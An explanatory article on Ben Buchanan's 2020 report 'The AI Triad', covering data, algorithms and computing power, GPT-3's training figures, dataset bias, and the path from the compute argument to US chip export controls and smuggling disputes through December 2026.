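# Ben Buchanan's "The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy" (2020)

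## The report and the ideas it builds on

*The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* is a short report by Ben Buchanan, an American scholar of cybersecurity and statecraft. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published it in August 2020. Buchanan wrote it for policymakers who need to know what artificial intelligence (AI) depends on, but not how to program it. His "AI triad" is data, algorithms and computing power, the three inputs to machine learning, which is the method behind most recent AI. He argues that a government needs different tools to affect each input, so its strategy should depend on which input it thinks matters most.

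The report is short enough that BlueDot Impact's audio version (2024) lasts only 39 minutes. The text opens with an executive summary and an introduction, then explains algorithms, data and computing power, and finally sets out what they mean for policymakers.

In 2020 Buchanan was an assistant teaching professor at Georgetown's School of Foreign Service and directed CSET's CyberAI Project, according to MIT Technology Review's profile *Ben Buchanan*. He had a doctorate in war studies and had written two books on cyber conflict. He worked in the Biden White House from 2021 to 2025. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ben Buchanan* lists his roles there as director for technology and national security on the National Security Council and special advisor for AI. He is now an assistant professor at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies, and he advises the AI company Anthropic,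 according to The Daily Beast.

### The thirteen-word summary

AI has no single authoritative definition. According to CSET's *Glossary*, the term commonly means the ability of a non-human system to do things people think require human intelligence. That definition describes a result and doesn't identify anything an official could count, fund or restrict. Buchanan instead describes a mechanism: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." He worries that officials who don't understand this mechanism will be slow to see what AI can do for the issues they care about and, maybe worse, will miss what it cannot yet do and overlook flaws such as hidden bias.

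The opening phrase, "machine learning systems", sets aside an older way of building AI. Programmers used to build expert systems: they took what human specialists knew and wrote it down as rules that a computer could process. Buchanan's example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and drew heavily on advice that grandmasters had supplied beforehand. In machine learning, developers write a program that derives its own rules from examples or experience. A chess program of this kind might play a great many games against itself and adjust its play after each win or loss. (Deep Blue is a slightly untidy example, because it also owed much of its strength to special chips that searched through enormous numbers of positions. It differs from machine learning in where its chess knowledge came from. Both approaches can take a lot of calculation.)

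Expert systems stalled in the 1990s. CNA (2020), a US defense research organization, describes an "AI winter", a long spell of little progress, from the mid-1990s to 2006. Neural networks, the kind of program that now dominates machine learning, already existed but stalled in the same years because they lacked good learning rules and enough computing power. CNA credits the revival after 2006 to cheap storage and growing amounts of data, faster learning algorithms, and exponential growth in computing power.

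An algorithm is a set of steps for carrying out a task. Buchanan concentrates on deep learning, a branch of machine learning in which the steps operate on a neural network. A neural network is a program made of many connected numerical units arranged in layers. Each connection has a strength, which is an adjustable number. These numbers are the network's parameters, and they determine what the network produces from a given input.

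"Learn" refers to training, which means adjusting the parameters so that the network does better at its task. For a program that writes text, training works roughly as follows. The network receives a passage and calculates a probability for each word that might come next. The training procedure compares this prediction with the actual next word and works out, for every parameter, whether a small increase would have made the error larger or smaller. It then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error and moves on to more text. After enough repetitions, the network predicts well and can generate new text by predicting one word after another.

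Data are the examples the network trains on, such as text, photographs or records of games. Computing power, or compute, means the calculations available for training or running a network and the chips that perform them. Each calculation is just an addition or a multiplication, but training is difficult because it takes so many of them.

Buchanan uses "algorithm" somewhat loosely. He writes that OpenAI, the company behind the language model GPT-3, devised an algorithm with around 175 billion learned parameters. Strictly, the engineers devised the network's layout and the training procedure, and training set the parameters' values. The distinction matters in practice to a security official because a training method is an idea that can spread through published papers, while a trained network is a very large file that its owner can restrict access to.

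### Where the three-way division comes from

Buchanan notes that computer scientists have long divided machine learning into the three inputs. He adds the claim that this division helps in thinking about policy.

Policy writers had also put the three together before him. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) attributed the surge of interest in AI since about 2010 to large sources of data, better machine learning methods and faster processors. It used the list to explain recent history, but not to organize the choices open to a government. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by a research affiliate of the MIT Media Lab, covered computing power in much more depth, with one part on the chip supply chain and the geopolitics of machine learning and another on computing power as a substitute for data.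 Buchanan's contribution was to name the set and ask what a state could do about each input.

### GPT-3 in numbers

Buchanan illustrates the triad with GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced three months before the report. GPT-3 continues whatever text a user gives it, and can produce, for example, a news story or a stanza in the style of a particular poet.

Buchanan writes that the engineers assembled almost a trillion words of data and filtered them down to around 540GB. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gives a slightly higher figure of 570GB, cut from 45 terabytes of compressed web text. OpenAI's researchers put a good deal of effort into choosing the text. They kept pages that resembled writing of known quality, removed near-duplicates, and added books, Wikipedia and a collection of pages gathered by following links. They did not run out of words, since GPT-3 went through Wikipedia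 about 3.4 times during training but took in less than half of the filtered web text.

The algorithm was less new than Buchanan's phrase "a clever algorithm" suggests. OpenAI's researchers reused the design of their previous model, GPT-2, but changed how some layers relate the words of a passage to one another. They changed the scale more, making both the network and its dataset about a hundred times the size of GPT-2's.

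For compute, the useful figure is in Buchanan's magazine article of the same month, *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, which he wrote for Foreign Affairs. He puts GPT-3's computing power at 3,640 quadrillion calculations per second, kept up for a day. A quadrillion is 10¹⁵ and a day has 86,400 seconds, so the total is

3,640 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ calculations.

The "day" here is part of a unit that measures the amount of computation, as a man-hour measures the amount of work, and not how long the training took. A machine performing one quadrillion calculations per second would have needed 3,640 days, or about ten years.

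OpenAI's researchers reached the same total from the other side, by counting what training requires. They divided the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and trained GPT-3 on 300 billion of them. To make a prediction, the computer performs one multiplication and one addition for each parameter and each token, which makes two calculations. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as much again, which brings the count to six. (This leaves out one operation, known as attention, that usually accounts for less than a tenth of the total.) Hence the rule:

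compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For GPT-3, that is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³, which matches the first figure apart from rounding.

The rule shows how closely the three inputs depend on one another. The number of tokens is a fact about the data, and the number of parameters is a choice in the design of the algorithm. Once a developer has settled both, the compute bill follows. A network twice as large costs twice as much to train on the same text, and a developer with a fixed supply of chips can afford a larger network only by training it on less. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists the quantities for GPT-3 and for two later models, Gopher and Chinchilla, both from the AI laboratory DeepMind:

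| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Calculations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 325 billion | 5.46 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.63 × 10²³ |

Gopher and Chinchilla took almost the same compute to train, but Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters, trained on four times as much text, and did better on most tests. Knowing how to divide compute between network size and text is a kind of algorithmic progress, and it can't be derived from the rule. The rule gives the compute used in a training run, but not the quality of the text or whether a better method would have got more out of the same chips.

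One phrase in the report greatly understates the computation used to train GPT-3. Buchanan writes that the computers ran for days, "performing quadrillions of calculations", but the total was 3.14 × 10²³, or about 314 million quadrillion. At the speed he gives in the article, the computers would have done a quadrillion calculations in less than a thousandth of a second. The figure was probably a rate per second that was mistakenly given as a total. The error doesn't affect the argument, but it hides the scale of computing power, the input that readers are least likely to have a feel for. The essay *Keep the Future Human* gives a more helpful comparison. If everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds, they would take around a billion years to do the 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ calculations used to train a more recent model. At the same rate, GPT-3's training would take them about six million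 years.

Buchanan's figure for the quality of GPT-3's writing also needs some care. He reports that the system "wrote some text that 88 percent of readers thought was convincingly human". OpenAI's researchers had GPT-3 write 25 short news articles from real headlines, and showed a mixture of these and human-written articles to about 80 people in the United States. The 88 percent matches the result for the article that fooled the most readers, a story about a split in the United Methodist Church, which they judged correctly only 12 percent of the time. Across all the articles, their accuracy averaged 52 percent, where guessing would give 50. That average is arguably more striking, since it means that readers could barely tell GPT-3's articles from human ones in general.

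In the same experiment, OpenAI's researchers also tested smaller versions of GPT-3, which had much the same design and had trained on the same number of tokens. Readers spotted articles by the smallest version, with 125 million parameters, 76 percent of the time. Their accuracy fell, a little unevenly, as the models grew, to 62 percent at 1.3 billion parameters, 55 percent at 13 billion, and 52 percent for the full model. With two parts of the triad, data and algorithms, held nearly constant, a larger network and the compute to train it were enough to make the writing more convincing. One experiment on short news articles cannot settle which input matters most in general, but it shows why a reader of OpenAI's paper in the summer of 2020 might have started to pay attention to chips.

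### Later use of the triad

The report has since become teaching material. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, recorded it as one of its core readings, and a participant's post, *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security*, lists it among the study materials for BlueDot's technical course. Policy writers have also borrowed the framework, often with alterations. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, built a 2023 guide for policymakers around data, algorithms and "microchips", the physical form of compute. Mittelsteadt and Skorup then sent the guide to the Federal Trade Commission in *Comments Urging a Sectoral Approach to AI and Cloud Services Competition* (2023). The AI Now Institute's *Computational Power and AI* (2023) cites Buchanan for a list that replaces algorithms with skilled labor. In *Bolstering U.S. AI Superiority*,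 a paper for the Aspen Institute, Frierson urged Congress to plan its AI spending around the original three components, with a fund for shared datasets, test centers for military algorithms and support for energy-efficient data centers.

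## What the report argues about each input

Buchanan explains algorithms, then data, then computing power, before turning to policy. This order suits a newcomer, because what counts as good data and how much computing power a system needs both depend on how the system learns. It isn't a ranking of the three inputs.

### Algorithms

Buchanan sorts algorithms into supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning, which differ in the kind of experience the system gets.

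In supervised learning, developers train a system on examples labeled with the right answers, such as photographs marked "truck" or "no truck". After enough training, the system can label new photographs itself. According to the course notes *AGI Safety Fundamentals* (2023), the report's military examples include Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that applied supervised learning to photos and videos from US drones, and predicting equipment failures in special operations helicopters. For the helicopters, the training examples might be sensor readings from past flights, each labeled with whether a part broke soon afterwards.

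Unsupervised learning looks for structure in data that isn't labeled with answers, often by sorting it into groups. To group customers, for instance, a program can turn each person's purchases into a list of numbers, measure how far apart the lists are, and put together the customers whose lists are close. A person then has to decide what the groups mean. A course participant's post on the report, *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security*, gives advertising as the everyday use and adds that the same technique can pick out the people in a social network who are most open to a particular message, which is useful to anyone running an influence campaign.

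(GPT-3 fits neither description neatly. Nobody labeled its text, but the next word in each passage served as the right answer. Researchers often call this self-supervised learning.)

In reinforcement learning, the system acts, receives a reward or a penalty, and adjusts to earn more reward. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way, by playing millions of games against itself without studying human games. Reinforcement learning appeals to military planners because it can find a series of moves that pays off only at the end. According to the report, as quoted by *AGI Safety Fundamentals*, neither of the other two kinds of machine learning "excels at the long-term strategic assessment and planning integral to national security".

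Reinforcement learning is much harder to apply to a military campaign than to chess, though. AlphaZero could play millions of games because simulating a game takes little computation, the rules are exact and the result is always clear. In chess and Go, both players can also see the whole board. A general has few past wars to learn from, no agreed score, and an opponent who hides things. Reinforcement learning does better on narrow military tasks that a computer can simulate well. In August 2020, the month of Buchanan's report, a program trained this way beat a US Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights, although it had perfect information about its opponent's position.

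Today's language models mix the three kinds. They learn first from raw text, then from people who demonstrate tasks or give feedback on answers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) counts this human labor among the inputs to AI. The categories are still useful for asking what a system has learned from, but a single system can now belong to more than one.

However a neural network learns, its parameters don't readily show why it made a decision. Engineers could find the rule behind an expert system's decision, but they cannot match each of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters to a rule. When a network labels a vehicle a missile launcher, an analyst gets the label and perhaps a confidence score, but no reasoning to check. This hardly matters for song recommendations, but it matters a great deal in sentencing, medical diagnosis or choosing targets. Buchanan lists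 the lack of transparency, along with bias, among AI's "current structural flaws" and thinks both need policy solutions as well as technical ones.

### Data

A supervised system cannot learn a fact that its training data lack, because training only reduces error on the examples it has. Suppose developers train a network to recognize ten types of aircraft and an eleventh type flies past. The network will choose one of its ten possible answers, maybe with high confidence. It can extend a pattern to new cases, such as a familiar aircraft seen from an unfamiliar angle, but nothing in its examples could have taught it that the eleventh type exists.

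The data must also resemble the cases the system will meet, in roughly the right proportions. An invented example shows why developers can miss a problem here. Suppose 95 percent of the faces in a dataset belong to one group and 5 percent to another, and the trained system makes errors on 1 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second. Its overall error rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% ≈ 2%.

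A developer who tests the system on similar data will see 98 percent accuracy and may well be satisfied, even though the error rate for people in the smaller group is ten times the average.

Bias can also enter through the answers in the training data. According to *Governance Course*, another reader's notes, the report's data section covers systems that help make parole decisions. If developers train such a system on parole boards' past decisions, and those boards were harsher on one group of prisoners, that harshness is part of the "right answer". A more accurate network will reproduce it more faithfully, and adding more records of the same kind doesn't help because they carry the same prejudice.

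The participant's post credits the report with calling the result "money laundering for bias". A prejudiced decision is turned into a number that looks neutral because a machine produced it. Opacity also does the most damage here, because a prisoner can challenge the reasons a parole board gives but has much less to challenge when a network's output comes without reasons.

In 2020, people in technology marketing and presidential primaries compared data to oil, a comparison Buchanan complains about in the Foreign Affairs article. The objection in the participant's post is that datasets, unlike barrels of oil, usually can't replace one another. A billion shopping records can't train a missile-warning system. Someone has to collect data that match the problem, and collecting military data is slow, expensive and often restricted.

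The comparison with oil also fails because data isn't consumed by use. A developer can train on the same text several times, and a thief can copy it while the owner still has it. So a country's total quantity of data is a poor measure of its strength in AI. It matters much more whether the country has the right data for a given task and can keep others from copying it.

Buchanan's own examples also show that data can't fully explain AI's progress. AlphaZero generated its own data by playing against itself, but it needed a great deal of computation.

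### Computing power

Buchanan draws here on Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Sutton argues that most researchers work as if the amount of computation available to them were fixed, in which case one of the few ways to improve a system is to build in what people know about the problem. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and vastly more of it becomes available over a slightly longer period than a typical research project. General methods can use the extra computation to overtake systems that rely on human knowledge, and the lesson is bitter because that knowledge is the researchers' own.

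Buchanan uses Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov to illustrate expert systems. Sutton, who also discusses the match, credits the victory to massive search and recalls the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The example is more awkward for Buchanan, since it suggests that computing power was already deciding contests before machine learning became dominant.

For the scale of the change, Buchanan cites a study by OpenAI, which found that the computation used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. The number is easier to grasp as a series of doublings:

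2¹⁸ ≈ 262,000, so 300,000-fold growth is a little over 18 doublings.

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Three doublings in six years would account for a factor of 8 in the 300,000-fold increase, leaving a factor of 37,500 to explain. Part of the rest came from chips that suit neural networks better because they do many calculations at once. Much of it came from developers who spent more money to use more chips and run them for longer.

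A later summary from CSET gives the doubling time as 3.4 months. At that rate, eighteen doublings take a little over five years, and a full six years would have produced growth of more than two million-fold. The figures are consistent because OpenAI compared AlexNet, an image-recognition network from autumn 2012, with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from autumn 2017, so "2012 to 2018" describes the period only loosely.

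Sutton's argument rests on the falling cost of computation, which happens whether or not anyone decides to spend more, but most of the 300,000-fold growth outpaced that fall and so required more spending. Budgets cannot double every 3.4 months for long. CSET's summary calls the trend unsustainable because of cost, hardware supply and engineering difficulty. Growth has slowed but not stopped. *Governance Course* reports a 2024 forecast by Sevilla and colleagues that training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until at least 2030. That is one doubling every six months, four times as often as under Moore's law.

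The OpenAI study's 300,000-fold figure measures how much more compute developers used, not how much their systems improved as a result. It therefore can't show that compute drove progress more than data and algorithms did, although *The AI Pentad, the CHARME²D Model* (2025) says the study showed this. Comparing the inputs would also require knowing how far data and algorithms improved over the same years and how much each improvement contributed. OpenAI's researchers chose to measure compute partly because it is much easier to count than data or algorithms.

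Sutton doesn't put chips above people in his essay either. The "general methods that leverage computation" he favors are algorithms, and someone has to invent them. Buchanan can fairly conclude from the two sources together that a policymaker who ignored compute in 2020 was ignoring the input that had grown fastest and most measurably.

### The levers for each input

Buchanan then sets out what a government should reach for if it decides that a given input deserves priority.

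If algorithms matter most, the resource to secure is people who can devise them. "The AI Triad" lists several tools for this: visa controls, industrial strategy, worker retraining, certificates for AI skills, and spending on education to relieve a shortage of AI faculty and teachers. Certificates help employers without AI experts, such as a small government office, judge whether an applicant is competent. A change in visa rules can bring in trained researchers within months. Faculty shortages take longer to fix and tend to worsen, because each professor who leaves for a company would have taught many of the researchers that companies and agencies later want to hire.

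Talent is less closely tied to algorithms than this scheme implies. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* uses the same triad but treats human capital as supporting all three inputs. Datasets need people to collect, clean and label them, and chip factories need engineers, so visa policy for chip engineers affects compute as well as talent.

If data matter most, one of the two kinds of lever in *Governance Course* is correcting bias in datasets, especially for high-stakes uses such as parole. In practice, an agency would have to compare error rates across groups, find out where the labels came from, and collect new examples where the old ones are sparse or prejudiced. The participant's post mentions a related proposal from researchers for a kind of nutrition label disclosing what went into a dataset or model and where it is known to fail.

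The other heading is the government's own data. The state holds medical records, satellite images and intelligence archives that no company could assemble, and it can decide who may train on them and how to protect them. *Governance Course* offers the guess that the internet is much bigger than the government's records, but that the records hold more useful information for their size. That seems right for specialized tasks. However, letting more people train on sensitive data conflicts with protecting it, because each researcher with access adds a way for it to leak, and a stolen copy can't be recovered.

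For compute, *Governance Course* describes the levers as mostly regulation of the supply chain. Chips suit this kind of regulation because they are physical objects that depend on a few specialized firms, some of which design the chips, some manufacture them, and some build the chip-making equipment. A government can ban sales of finished chips, which limits what a rival can train in the near future, or ban sales of the equipment, which limits what the rival can later make for itself.

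The largest training runs cost so much that only a handful of companies can pay for them. "The AI Triad" argues that governments should therefore think about supplying computing power to universities and smaller institutions, as well as denying it to adversaries.

Buchanan presents all this as options with trade-offs. None of the report's headings announces recommendations, and the abstract calls the triad "a framework for decision-making in national security policy". Buchanan does not specify how many visas to issue or which chips to control.

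### Is the ranking "an academic question"?

Buchanan explains what follows from each ranking of the three inputs, then concludes that the ranking is "an academic question". A government needs a strategy for all three, and their relative importance changes as the technology develops.

This is hard to reconcile with the argument just before it. If an official who favors algorithms should work on visas, and one who favors compute should work on export controls, then ranking the inputs is a practical question, because the ranking determines where money and attention go.

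The two positions can be reconciled, but only by separating two possible meanings of "matters most." It could mean the input that machine learning depends on most, but in that sense the question is academic and has no good answer. A system learns nothing if it lacks either data or chips, so dividing the credit between them is a bit like asking whether the length or the width of a field contributes more to its area.

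But the input that "matters most" could also mean the one currently limiting a particular country, which can usually be identified. A laboratory with idle chips and too little text gains nothing from more chips. A university with excellent researchers but no chips gains little from another professor. The limiting input differs between countries and between years, which fits Buchanan's remark that priorities shift. Which input matters most can also depend on the government's aim, because the one that would help most at home may not be the easiest to deny to a rival.

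Timing gives Buchanan's conclusion some further support, whether or not he had it in mind. Training a new researcher takes most of a decade, and building a chip factory takes several years. In the period he describes, the compute used in top training runs grew more than tenfold every year. A government that waited to see which input was scarcest before building it up would often be too late, so it makes sense to keep some effort going on all three. But an official without enough money for everything can't use "a strategy for all three" to decide what to give up.

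### The United States and China

Buchanan's introduction refers in general terms to the "economic competitiveness of nations" and never mentions China, which may surprise readers who know the triad from later debates about chips.

In the Foreign Affairs article, Buchanan writes that China does well in both data and algorithms, because its bureaucracy gathers huge amounts of data and its technology firms have made notable progress, though he warns against overstating these strengths. By the report's reasoning, the claim about data needs particular care, because a large stock of surveillance records is an advantage in surveillance but may be of little use for guiding a submarine. A separate CSET brief covers the obstacles to comparing the United States and China on data for military AI.

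Buchanan thinks controls on chips may help the United States for years but could also push China to build its own chip industry. This warning implies that China is weaker in computing power, because controls can only have this effect if China depends on foreign suppliers for something it cannot yet make.

Both halves of the warning are plausible. At first, the controls hold China back. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, a country that falls two years behind in chips has a sixteenth of the computing power it would otherwise have had, assuming it can't make up the difference by buying more of the older chips. Over time, though, the controls also help Chinese chip manufacturers. Before the controls, a Chinese company had little reason to buy a worse chip from one of them when it could import a better one. Now it has to buy the Chinese chip, and its money funds the manufacturer's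 next attempt at a better one. If those attempts succeed, China will have the chips it needs and the United States will no longer be able to hold it back by restricting exports.

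## The case for putting computing power first

In the report, Buchanan calls the ranking of the three inputs academic, but in the Foreign Affairs article of the same month he puts computing power first. He writes that officials pay a great deal of attention to data and algorithms but treat computing power as a "boring commodity". He thinks this is a mistake, because computing power is the input in which the United States and its allies have a structural advantage over China.

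Buchanan's case is partly technical: he argues that GPT-3's data and algorithm would have been useless without enormous computing power. That is true, but it doesn't justify putting computing power first, since the chips would have been just as useless without text to train on. His argument about leverage is much stronger. China did well in data and algorithms, and the United States had no obvious way to take either away. But China was behind in chips, and the United States and a few allies made most of what it needed to catch up.

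### China's position in 2020

According to Buchanan's article, China imported 84 percent of its computer chips. Non-Chinese companies made half of the chips produced inside the country, so Chinese companies supplied only about

(100% − 84%) × ½ = 8%

of the total. Even Chinese factories relied mainly on Western designs, software and equipment. American companies dominated the software for designing chips, and the leading factories were in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. Japan, the Netherlands and the United States together held more than 90 percent of the market for chip-making equipment.

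China had long been trying to change this. In 1977 its planners expected to be internationally competitive within several years, but they failed because of technical barriers, bad planning and a shortage of experienced engineers. The government tried again in 2014 with a national investment fund, "the big fund", and aimed to meet 80 percent of the country's demand for chips by 2030. Meanwhile, factories were getting more expensive. A new one cost upward of $20 billion in 2020, and Buchanan cites a rule of thumb that the cost doubles every four years. At that rate, a country that needs eight years to catch up would pay four times as much for a factory.

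Buchanan would use this advantage by restricting China's access to chip-making equipment rather than to chips. A ban on chips gives Chinese manufacturers customers who would otherwise have bought foreign chips. A ban on equipment makes it harder for those manufacturers to supply any customers, and Buchanan thinks China is less likely to develop the machines on its own. The most advanced machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light and took decades to develop. The Trump administration had set a precedent in 2018 by persuading the Netherlands to block the export of a $150 million machine to China. Buchanan warned that time to act was probably running out.

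He thought the United States should also invest in its own chip industry, because denial alone wasn't enough. He pointed to telecommunications, where the country had ceded much of the sector to Huawei and others. He also repeated the report's call to give academics access to compute, arguing that if research moves entirely into large companies, universities will find it harder to train the next experts.

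### Why chips are easier to control than data or ideas

Four years after Buchanan's article, Sastry and colleagues made the general argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They identified four properties that make compute a good place for governments to intervene.

Computing power is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold. It is quantifiable, so officials can write rules with numerical limits. Its supply chain is also concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and TSMC depends on ASML's machines.

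Data and algorithms mostly lack these properties because both are easy to copy. A shipment of 10,000 chips can only be in one place, and anyone who wants another 10,000 must buy them from the same few suppliers.

This makes compute easier for a government to reach, not more important to machine learning than the other inputs, though ease of reach is arguably more useful for an official to know about. The argument is weaker for small systems, because a model that runs on a single machine leaves little for an inspector to detect. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone.

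### How the idea reached the White House

Buchanan looked back on all this in late 2025, in an interview with Jordan Schneider for ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. He traces his conviction about compute to two events in 2020. One was GPT-3. The other was a paper on "scaling laws" by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. They trained language models of many sizes and found that the error in predicting text fell along a smooth curve as compute grew, provided that the network and the data grew too:

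error ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, a reduction of about 11 percent. The gain is small for the money, but a developer could estimate in advance roughly how much a larger budget would reduce the error. GPT-3 provided some evidence of what a model with a lower error could do, which the curve did not show.

Buchanan joined the White House in 2021 with a small group who shared this view, and they spent that year and the next putting export controls in place. Officials justified the controls by pointing to the use of advanced chips in nuclear weapons work and codebreaking, among other things, so people could support the controls without believing in extremely powerful AI.

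The October 2022 rules restricted equipment for making advanced chips, as well as chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China, the A800 and H800, that had slower connections but still had a great deal of computing power. In October 2023 the government dropped the connection test and added one for performance density, or performance per unit of chip area. On the same day, it put 13 entities on a restricted list, consisting of two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries. Factories now need a license to supply them with chips, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

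Regulators measure a chip's speed as "total processing performance" (TPP), which is its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200, an Nvidia chip that became central to the dispute, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored about 2,370, less than a sixth as much. (TPP leaves out memory, in which the H20 was strong. That made it better at running models than its score suggests.)

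The Biden administration's last major step was the "diffusion framework" of January 2025, which extended licensing to the whole world. Close allies were largely exempt, while most other countries faced a cap of 790 million TPP each, or about 50,000 chips of the H200's performance. The framework also covered the trained parameters of the most powerful closed models, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. Without this control, a country that can't buy the chips could steal or buy the models trained on them. But most companies did not have to comply until May 15, 2025, and that month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the framework.

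### The rules in December 2026

Since then, the policy on sales to China has changed several times. The administration stopped H20 exports in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. President Trump then decided to allow sales of the much faster H200. According to Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers that Trump first asked for 50 percent of the proceeds, Huang offered 15, and they settled on 25.

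The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned that decision into a rule in January. The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, used to refuse such sales by default. It now reviews them case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of every shipment. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they must enter the United States for testing before going to China, and the government collects its 25 percent as an import tariff. Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received.

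Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but they could rent them from data centers in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security also closed this gap in November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a license to supply data centers that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centers that already had such customers have 90 days to get a license or face future export restrictions. The rule formally repeals the diffusion framework but requires licenses for five countries with a high risk of diversion. The Trump administration thus returned to controlling sales to third countries, on a smaller scale.

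| What a buyer wants | US rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's newest chips, for use in China | Presumption of denial |
| H200-class chips, shipped from the United States to China | Case-by-case review, with testing, a volume cap and a 25 percent tariff |
| Advanced chips for a Chinese company's own data center abroad | Presumption of denial |
| A data center abroad that rents large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | License required, case-by-case review |
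| Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | License required, except for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting rules |

American permission has not led to many sales. In July a US commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China, as Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, but in November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping. This was likely because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, which left around 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, as AsiaOne reported in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story.

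### Smuggling

When Schneider asked about state capacity, Buchanan raised the objection that the US government can't enforce the controls, which he says he never heard at the time. He rejects it but concedes there are "real questions on enforcement". Events in 2026 have made the objection harder to dismiss.

On December 3, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believes smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that he had long denied this. Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia. US officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, which it denies. Huang said Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspections gave Nvidia the impression that Megaspeed didn't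 want it to look at some of the boxes. He maintains that Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

The government was also slow. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 but did not ask Nvidia for its sales records until May 2025. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* that the Treasury secretary accused the department of being late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If so, better inspectors would not have solved the problem.

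Nobody knows how many chips have got through, but the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). An H100-generation chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, so this would be roughly a million chips, or fewer if many are newer models that use more power. That would be more than the whole stock waiting in Hong Kong.

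If the estimate is even roughly right, the controls are failing to stop a large number of chips. But the smuggling is also evidence against the idea that China no longer needs American chips. Buyers who go through intermediaries pay extra and risk losing their supply, and they would have little reason to do so if they could get enough equally good chips at home.

### Do the controls preserve a lead or speed up China's own industry?

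They can do both, and the balance depends on time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that controls cut China's computing power to a quarter of what it would have been. Suppose they also stimulate Chinese manufacturers, so that the country's supply grows 2.5-fold a year instead of doubling. China is then worse off until

(2.5 ÷ 2)^t = 4, which gives t ≈ 6 years.

After that, China has more compute than it would have had without any controls. If supply triples every year instead, the break-even point comes after about three and a half years. If China can't get the machines it needs to expand its factories, growth doesn't speed up and the break-even point never comes. Chip controls mostly determine the size of the initial cut, while equipment controls mostly determine the growth rate, so Buchanan's preference for equipment controls in 2020 was sound.

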